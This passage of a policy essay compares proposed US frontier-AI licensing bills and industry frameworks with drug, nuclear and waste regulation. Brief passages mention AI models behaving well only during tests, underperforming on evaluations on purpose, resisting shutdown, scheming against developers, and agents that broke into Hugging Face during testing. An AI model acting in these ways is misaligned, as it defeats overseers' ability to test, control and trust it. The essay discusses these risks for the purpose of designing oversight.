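The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Without the rule on internal use, a company could use a dangerous model for its own research without asking permission. Hashim and colleagues call this the strongest of the current bills, but point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

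The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the clearest licensing proposal. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers do before selling a new drug. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organisations would test the models.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's summary of its accompanying legislative framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies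 that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

Anthropic's proposed framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer would have to submit a model to testing, but could release it unless the government acted to stop it. A short-staffed or slow regulator would therefore delay a new aircraft but not a new AI model.

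### Bills that make the government prove the danger

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of the sponsors' broader draft of the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI treaty would ban training.

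The duties would grow with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to their unredacted records.

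The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both the likelihood and the size of the benefits and harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. The model would fail under a rule that capped the chance of such a disaster at 0.1 per cent.

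The developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

A developer could release a model without the verifier's approval. To stop one, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that it posed an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning a present or impending risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew the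 final order only after a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so a blocked developer would know what it still had to fix, as the Swiss waste company did after the government's partial refusal in 1988.

Trahan published a revised version in early December, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

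Another bill introduced on 23 July, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", with fines of up to $2 million a day for companies without one. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Inspectors could test the switch by ordering a company to use it, much as offshore regulators tested a capping stack, but a drill would not show whether the switch worked on a model that was trying to avoid being shut down.

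Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block some unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of that month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

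A requirement to take reasonable steps applies to the developer's conduct, so a company could meet it and still release a dangerous model that nobody knew how to make safer.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. In June, Anthropic had wanted the government to be able to stop models that posed a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. A risk can be significant long before it is imminent, so the government would have had to wait much longer to act under the bill than under the June framework.

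### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What someone must show | Who must show it | Who judges | What happens while it is unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody may develop superintelligence |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | That development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Researchers and governments | A council led by the United States and China | No training above 10²⁴ operations |
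| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | That a model meets government standards, and that the company keeps within any pace limit | The developer | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | That a model qualifies for approval | The developer | A new regulator, using independent verifiers | No release |
| Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | Test results on four dangers | The developer, through a third party | The government | Release, unless the government blocks it |
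| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | To stop a model, an imminent catastrophic risk | The government | The Commerce Secretary, then the courts | The model stays available |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | The developer, on request | The Commerce Secretary, then the courts | Release, unless the government blocks it |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government | A court | The model stays available |

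None of the American proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress.

### Who wants a hard condition

Supporters of a halt want a condition that is hard to meet and, unlike Sweden's Centre Party in 1977, say so openly. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably share human goals, and that developers are not on course to find out before they build one. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry has to guard against far smaller risks. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. Their treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk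 of authoritarian abuse. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

Amodei accepts the need for binding rules but wants a condition that developers can meet today. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so early rules would have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Now that models can find serious software flaws on a large scale, he wants mandatory testing, but he would leave stricter measures until AI resembles nuclear material more than aircraft. He also wants protection against political favouritism, a reasonable concern given that the government had blocked Anthropic's models.

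A developer benefits from a standard that its own models already pass. Critics have some reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, because in February it gave up its promise to pause and by October it was circulating a weaker bill. However, Anthropic says its June framework would have given the government more power than any bill then before Congress.

Safety and consumer groups object to letting developers write the standard. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and others called for mandatory standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

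The groups also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Whether federal law should override state law was one of the main disputes of the year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, but the company's October bill would have overridden some state laws. After criticism, the company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

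### The fear of helping rivals and large firms

Opponents of licensing argue that it would give China the lead in AI. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

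Some supporters of a halt agree with part of this argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt has to be international, while the administration prefers voluntary cooperation with companies. How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how long a condition delays a release. A 30-day review uses up a sixth of a six-month lead if development stops during it, and less if the developer can keep working. A halt lasting decades would use up the whole lead unless China stopped too.

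Opponents also fear that licensing would entrench the largest firms. Testing costs much the same whatever a company's size, so a $20 million testing bill would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $5 billion a year and 40 per cent at one earning $50 million. Rogers's study of medical devices supports this concern, since many more new firms entered the market after the FDA relaxed its rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it also looks suspicious when market leaders ask for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023.

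The FRONTIER Act's size tiers answer part of this objection by reserving the most expensive duties for the few companies that can easily afford them. However, a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A well-funded newcomer with few customers could train a model that helps people make weapons, and it would not have to hire a verifier until its revenue passed $5 billion. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research, whatever they earn, but newcomers would then have to pay for tests before they had any revenue.

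## Where does AI differ from reactors, drugs and refrigerants?

Some differences between AI and the older technologies call for stricter conditions on AI, and others make any condition harder to enforce. A model can do harm before its developer sells it, so a condition on release may come too late. No agreed test shows that a model is safe, so a drug-style licence would imply more assurance than regulators could give. A country that slows AI development for safety might also lose its lead to one that does not, which was never a serious worry with nuclear waste.

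### What drug approval takes for granted

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who traced the FDA's power to its reputation, has also asked whether the agency's methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Ezell argue that approval regulation is strong because it combines compulsory tests with the power to refuse a product.

Requiring approval before sale works in medicine under conditions that took most of a century to develop. The product is an identifiable molecule, and the regulator knows which firms make drugs. Doctors know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and statisticians can estimate how often they occur. The regulator can see that trials are taking place. Insurers, doctors and police make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale.

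Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not rule out licensing. American drug regulation began in 1906 with inspections and removals after sale, and regulators gained the power to refuse a new drug decades later. AI regulators could likewise learn what to define and measure from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers improve the tests. The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois may now provide some of that experience.

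They acknowledge that this gradual approach might not work for the worst AI disasters, which could leave nobody able to improve the rule. Regulators could learn from drug disasters because the country survived them.

### Harm before release

Few people would gain by stealing a drug that was shelved after failing its trials, but someone who steals an unreleased AI model can run it. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A licence that applied only to releases would not have covered that test.

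This is a reason to move the condition earlier. Some older rules applied before the danger began. Sweden stopped reactor owners from loading fuel, and an American drug company needs clearance before its first human trial. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the equivalents for AI might be approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or operating a large data centre.

Regulators who decide whether to license an AI model before it is trained have weaker evidence than those who decide afterward. A drug company can show the FDA animal results before it tests a drug on people. An AI developer can show results from its smaller models, but a dangerous ability may appear only in the larger model it wants to train.

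### Models that keep changing

A medicine approved in 1990 is the same molecule today, so doctors can pool evidence from everyone who has taken it. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and other firms alter them by training them further or connecting them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say what counts as a new product, or whether test results for one version apply to the next.

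Because AI models are replaced quickly, a delay also takes up a larger share of their commercial life. If a company replaces a model after four months, a 30-day review that holds up its release uses a quarter of that time, compared with less than half a per cent of a 20-year drug patent. Regulators will therefore be under pressure to work fast or let models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release but let developers go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Such a requirement would be effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to evaluate every release on time.

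But frequent releases also give a regulator more leverage. Drug companies have a strong reason to behave well with the FDA, because much of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. Sweden's government lost its leverage over a reactor owner once the reactor had its permit, whereas an AI company would have to apply again within months.

Firms can adapt a model after its developer releases it, which raises the question of whether to regulate the developer or those firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove that a low safety standard imposed only on the adapting firm can make the product less safe than having no standard. In their example, a developer and an adapting firm each add to a product's safety score. Each firm's cost is the square of what it adds, and the product's revenue equals its final score.

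If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product scores 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the adapting firm to deliver a product that scores at least 0.49. The developer can then add nothing, because the adapting firm must reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit doing so. The score drops to 0.49. By the same formulas, a standard of 0.38 would lower the score further, to 0.38.

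The proof assumes that the developer moves first, that both firms share the revenue, that costs rise with the square of the effort, and that everyone obeys the rule. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which may not hold for dangers that mostly threaten other people. A standard at or above the level the firms would have reached anyway cannot backfire. Laufer and colleagues also find that standards for both firms can help everyone. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles the safety score and leaves both firms better off, because neither has to worry that the other will do less than its share. Most American licensing proposals cover developers, so this result is mainly a reason not to leave them out.

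### No agreed test

Drug regulators mostly know what could go wrong and can estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, it may be impossible to estimate the probability of known dangers, and some dangers may be ones nobody has imagined. The usual test is *red teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, but testers tend to look for problems they have already thought of. Financial regulators made that mistake before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

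An AI model resembles a nuclear waste repository more than a pill in that nobody can run the decisive test. But AI has an advantage over both, because researchers can copy a model, attack it thousands of times without harming a patient, and examine its internal workings. This helps most with narrow questions, such as whether a filter stops requests about weapons, and much less with whether a model would try to escape human control.

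A regulator also has to know that the tests took place. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, even though the industry had a long history of supervision. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI.

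### Safety research and stronger models compete for chips

The demand for waste research cost Swedish reactor owners money, but geologists did the drilling, and the work did not take engineers or equipment away from the owners' main business. In AI, the people who can make a model safer can often also make it more capable, and both kinds of work need the same chips.

In the reference case of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an AI company uses 45 per cent of its chips to serve customers, 50 per cent to build stronger models and 5 per cent for safety research. If a regulator demands more safety research and the company takes the extra chips from model-building, the demand also delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time. If the company takes them from serving customers, stronger models arrive on schedule and customers get less service.

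A spending requirement is also easy to satisfy on paper, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, says that regulators would find the two kinds of research very hard to tell apart. It proposes making companies publish their safety work, so that a company that did capability research under the safety label would be paying for results it had to share with its competitors. The group admits that companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The requirement would start at about 5 per cent of computing power and might later rise to 25 per cent.

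### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group points out that this is far higher than aviation's limit for catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour. But a cap might delay AI for years, and a government worried about rivals will want to limit the delay too.

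In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a regulator can promise both. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The risk ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, or 4.92 per cent a month in total.

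| Step | Figure in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|
| Danger of the final model with no safety research | 2.82 a month |
| Cap on danger | 0.0492 a month |
| Reduction needed | About 57 times, or 5.8 halvings |
| Time per halving, with all computing power on safety | 2.9 months |
| Shortest time needed | 17.2 months |
| Time available | 18 + 12 = 30 months |
| Lowest productivity that could work | 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57 of the assumed level |

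The danger in the table is the expected number of catastrophes per month, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months even with every chip used for safety research, because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so 20 times the usual computing power makes the research only about 2.7 times as fast.

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises. Even 0.57 would be too low in practice, because the calculation leaves no chips for building the model. Gan describes one plan that works at 0.69 or above. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original schedule 12 months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so building models takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan,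 customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan's analysis does not settle whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The group put the chance of an AI takeover at 75 per cent if AI development goes ahead at full speed, and thought that a good safety regime might cut it to about 40 per cent. It said it was highly uncertain and gave the figures "for the sake of example". Gan worked backwards from those two percentages to derive the productivity of safety research.

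Other forecasters think the danger is much lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent and the cap stayed the same, the final model's danger would be about 12 times the cap. The same arithmetic then gives 10.5 months of safety research and a minimum productivity of about 0.35. Gan instead lowers the cap along with the danger, which leaves the minimum productivity at 0.57.

The model also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure the danger, and that safety knowledge gained on today's AI systems will protect against later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the year-of-safety plan, the plan would need more productive research than Gan assumes.

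A regulator could set a cap that looked hard but reachable, and learn only later that nobody could meet it in the time allowed. Dropping the deadline would turn the cap into a moratorium of unknown length. In Gan's simulations, which use invented inputs, the cap delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Unlike AI regulators, Sweden's ministers could wait for better evidence about rock without worrying that another country would bury its nuclear waste first.

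### Inspectors can count chips but not copies

History gives more reason for optimism about controlling physical things than about controlling information. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, RAND, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1949, but governments could still monitor nuclear material, tests and missiles. American export controls on encryption failed because software is easy to copy. A trained AI model is also a file, so it can be copied in the same way.

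During training, AI resembles nuclear technology. Training a frontier model still takes large data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell think the companies supplying the computing power could notice an undeclared training run. Once someone has published or stolen the model, it resembles encryption, and a regulator can do little about the copies. This is another argument for conditions on training.

Vermeer also explains why AI developers may not repeat the voluntary pause in genetic engineering of 1974–75. That pause held because a fairly small community of biologists agreed the risks were real. Scientists later called for a halt to editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies. He went to prison for breaking Chinese rules. Vermeer found no comparable agreement about the risks of AI in 2024. Many people inside the leading companies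 have since called for a slower pace but have not agreed to stop.

### Rivals at home and abroad

A licence could help with competition inside one country, because it would bind every company at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same scenario to three competing laboratories. They finish the dangerous period in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common limit chosen to serve their joint interests. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This supports Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, but it also supports binding rules.

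Foreign companies are harder to regulate. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral US ban on work on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after campaigners called for a ban.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that giving up safety rules does not produce a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and rivals soon acquire any dangerous abilities the leader rushed to build. But fast copying also supports the opposing argument, because a short lead is easier to lose during a delay.

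A country can't be sure how long it would have before a rival caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival starting six months behind would take 12 months, twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimate. In Gan's model, such a rival gets about four fifths of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as it runs out of things to copy. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to learn from or steal.

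A badly chosen domestic rule could still make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk cap lowers the danger from the leader's models but raises the total danger if the rival keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most towards the end, when both countries' models are very capable, so the rival can catch up.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a counterpart to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, in which countries could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their AI rules. The import ban would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

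Medicines offer some encouragement, because Europe used to have weaker drug rules than the United States and eventually tightened them instead of using them to attract companies. But unsafe drugs mainly hurt patients in the country that approves them, which gives each government its own reason to be strict, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt people anywhere.

### Could self-interest lead to a halt?

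*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that every country gains by racing. It models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. In the model, a state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it does, the system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and ruining both states.

Whether the states race depends on how bad each thinks that ruin would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both race if ruin is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if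 it does not. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to bring victory.

A government that expected human extinction would be well above the upper threshold, but one that expected only a serious accident might be below the lower one. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what governments will do, since the American reviews ordered in June 2026 are still voluntary. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model also leaves out cheating, since each state makes a single choice and cannot go back on it.

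Gan studies an agreed pause in which a state can cheat. Both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project could move. In the scenario, a rival that needs 12 months to catch up at the start needs less than six after two years. Each side has less time to discover cheating and respond, so it needs more monitoring. After almost 19 months, the necessary monitoring is a greater burden to one of them than the agreement is worth. If both sides also carried out safety research that the other could verify, the agreement would hold for about 25 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

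The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. In Gan's scenario, halving the cost of monitoring would make a pause last almost 32 months, and doubling it would make a pause impossible from the start.

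## How could a licence condition for frontier AI be written to produce safety research?

A licence condition is most likely to produce safety research if developers can tell from it what evidence would win approval, and if somebody has a duty to answer them. Legislators could already write one for some dangers, such as AI help with making known weapons. For an AI that might escape human control, nobody knows what evidence would be enough, so even a well-written condition would act as a halt, which some people want.

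A legislature might start with the demand "no release until the system is proven safe". The three drafts below are invented, but each resembles a rule that a government has used or an organisation has proposed.

### Absolute proof

> No developer may release a frontier model until it has proved that the model is absolutely safe.

No developer could comply because, as Amodei writes, "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". A company that took the wording literally would expect to gain nothing from safety research. It could move abroad, or keep its best model for its own staff, because the draft restricts only release.

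The rule could then change from a ban to a formality without any amendment, depending on how officials read "absolutely". A strict official would refuse every model. An official under pressure would accept a weaker meaning, as a Swedish parliamentary committee did before the Stipulation Act passed. Because the draft doesn't specify how much weaker, developers would gain more from hiring lawyers than from hiring researchers.

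### An agency that need not answer

> No developer may release a frontier model until the national AI agency has found it safe.

This draft resembles drug law, except that the agency has no duty to test anything, publish a standard or reply. A developer could do excellent research and still wait indefinitely, like the Californian power companies that needed a federal waste repository. It would probably spend its money on access to officials rather than research. It would also have little to take to court, because the draft entitles it to nothing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI approval rules, advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when.

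The American government came close to this arrangement in 2026, although its officials did act. Two weeks after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a full launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Because the criteria are unpublished, a company in OpenAI's position can't tell which safeguard would have let it launch on time, and it learns instead to stay on good terms with officials. Large companies have at least seen the rules, but officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Center for American Progress also fears that a president could secretly approve a favoured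 company's model and hold back a rival's.

A deadline for the agency's decision is the obvious way to limit delay, but the law must also say what happens if the agency misses it. If developers may release their models once the deadline passes, an understaffed agency will approve models by default, and if they must keep waiting, the delay has the same effect as a ban while it lasts. A court could instead order the agency to reply to the application with reasons, without ordering it to approve the model.

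### Stages tied to stated abilities

> Before anyone uses a new frontier model, except to test it, examiners must test it for the abilities listed in this Act. If they cannot rule out a listed ability, nobody, including the developer's own staff, may use the model until the agency accepts evidence that the safeguards for that ability work. The agency must answer within 60 days and, if it refuses, say what evidence is missing.

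The list might begin like this:

| Stated ability | What the developer must show | How examiners check |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon | Filters stop the help, even when skilled people try to get round them | Paid attackers get a fixed number of hours to break the filters |
| Breaks into well-defended networks unaided | The model cannot reach outside systems, and monitors catch it trying | Examiners stage break-in attempts in a copy of the developer's systems |
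| Does most AI research unaided | People can still understand, check and stop its work | Examiners sample the records, but nobody knows what result would be enough |

The weapons condition gives a developer a reason to do research, because better filters allow an earlier release. Anthropic built filters like these under its own policy, so the standard can be met.

The most complete plan of this kind is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in a year, and it applies to internal use as well as release. A regulator would set minimum standards for each company's safety framework. If the company and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they resolved the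 disagreement. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

A developer could try to escape a staged condition by training its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's records for signs of cheating. A model might also have a dangerous ability that nobody listed. ARI would have examiners report such dangers at once so officials could use the emergency power. The draft would not prevent an accident during testing, like the break-in at Hugging Face, unless the agency also had to approve the test environment.

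### What a safety case contains

For the higher stages, the developer would submit a safety case. British nuclear regulators introduced these in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed them for AI, in company policies as well as government rules. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it shows the parts:

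- **Claim:** the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
- **Context:** the company uses the model internally.
- **Argument:** to cause such harm, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and also to understand its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- **Evidence:** published research and an analysis of threats support the first step, and tests on substitute tasks support the second.

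The safety case's logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its steps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who worked about a day a week for three months. They disputed the claim that causing severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody hid anything in either case, though only the CrowdStrike failure exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. If one bad change by a trusted insider can do that much damage, a model with the same access might need to deceive people only once.

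The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything. Gemini may well have been safe, but an examiner could not have relied on this document to conclude that it was. The review took about four person-months, so the same six people working full time would have needed about three weeks, well within a 60-day limit.

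Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case written after training tends to rely only on tests having found nothing wrong. It can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. A licence could reduce this danger by requiring a first version of the safety case before training starts.

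They also object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because an engineer needs freedom to fit the argument to the system. But a licensing agency needs something it can check. The law could satisfy both by specifying the harm and the tests that a claim must pass, and leaving the argument to the developer.

### Testers with access

An examiner who sees only what the developer sends can assess only those documents. Anthropic has given the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators are meant to assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise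 calls for auditors to have deep but secure access to information that companies do not publish.

Testing models and inspecting companies catch different failures. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and an inspection can show that the company never ran the test. ARI wants both. It says there is no healthy market in independent AI auditors, so government examiners would do all the work at first and private ones would join later. Developers would pay private auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer would choose its own verifier.

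### Paying for research that rivals can use

Developers have weak incentives to fund safety research that everyone needs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes this to high upfront costs, benefits that go to rivals, and competition for customers. Sharing the cost can make the research worthwhile for each developer.

Sweden dealt with a similar problem by charging reactor owners a fee on every kilowatt-hour. A government could likewise charge a fee on large training runs and use it to pay independent researchers. For the same purpose, the AI Futures Project wants companies to spend a share of their computing power on published safety research or donate that share to outside nonprofits. The group would start with a small share because little would be lost if companies wasted it all on making models more capable. Auditors could let a company withhold some of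 its code from publication, but not progress in capabilities.

Trout proposes making developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. The insurer would pay for disasters, so it would have a reason to inspect its members and fund safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but acknowledges that insured companies may take less care and that insurers sometimes set prices too low. Insurance is also little help against a disaster that leaves no insurer to pay claims and nobody to receive the money.

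Rivals can also share tests, as the makers of CFC substitutes did. Those companies were all testing the same molecules, whereas each AI company has its own model, so a good result for one model is little evidence about another. AI companies can still share methods. Google DeepMind published the tests behind its safety case, and several companies give METR information for a joint risk report. Once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it, so a regulator would also need private tests. Amodei says some cooperation between rivals is legally difficult without government support. A licensing law could expressly permit joint safety testing.

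| Tool | What exists in December 2026 | What a staged licence still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Google DeepMind's own rules call for one at certain danger levels; British government researchers have written templates | An outside judge whose refusal counts |
| Testers with access | Voluntary at Anthropic; six companies have promised to hire auditors | A legal right of entry, and enough examiners |
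| Fee or share of computing power | Proposals | A law or a trial run |
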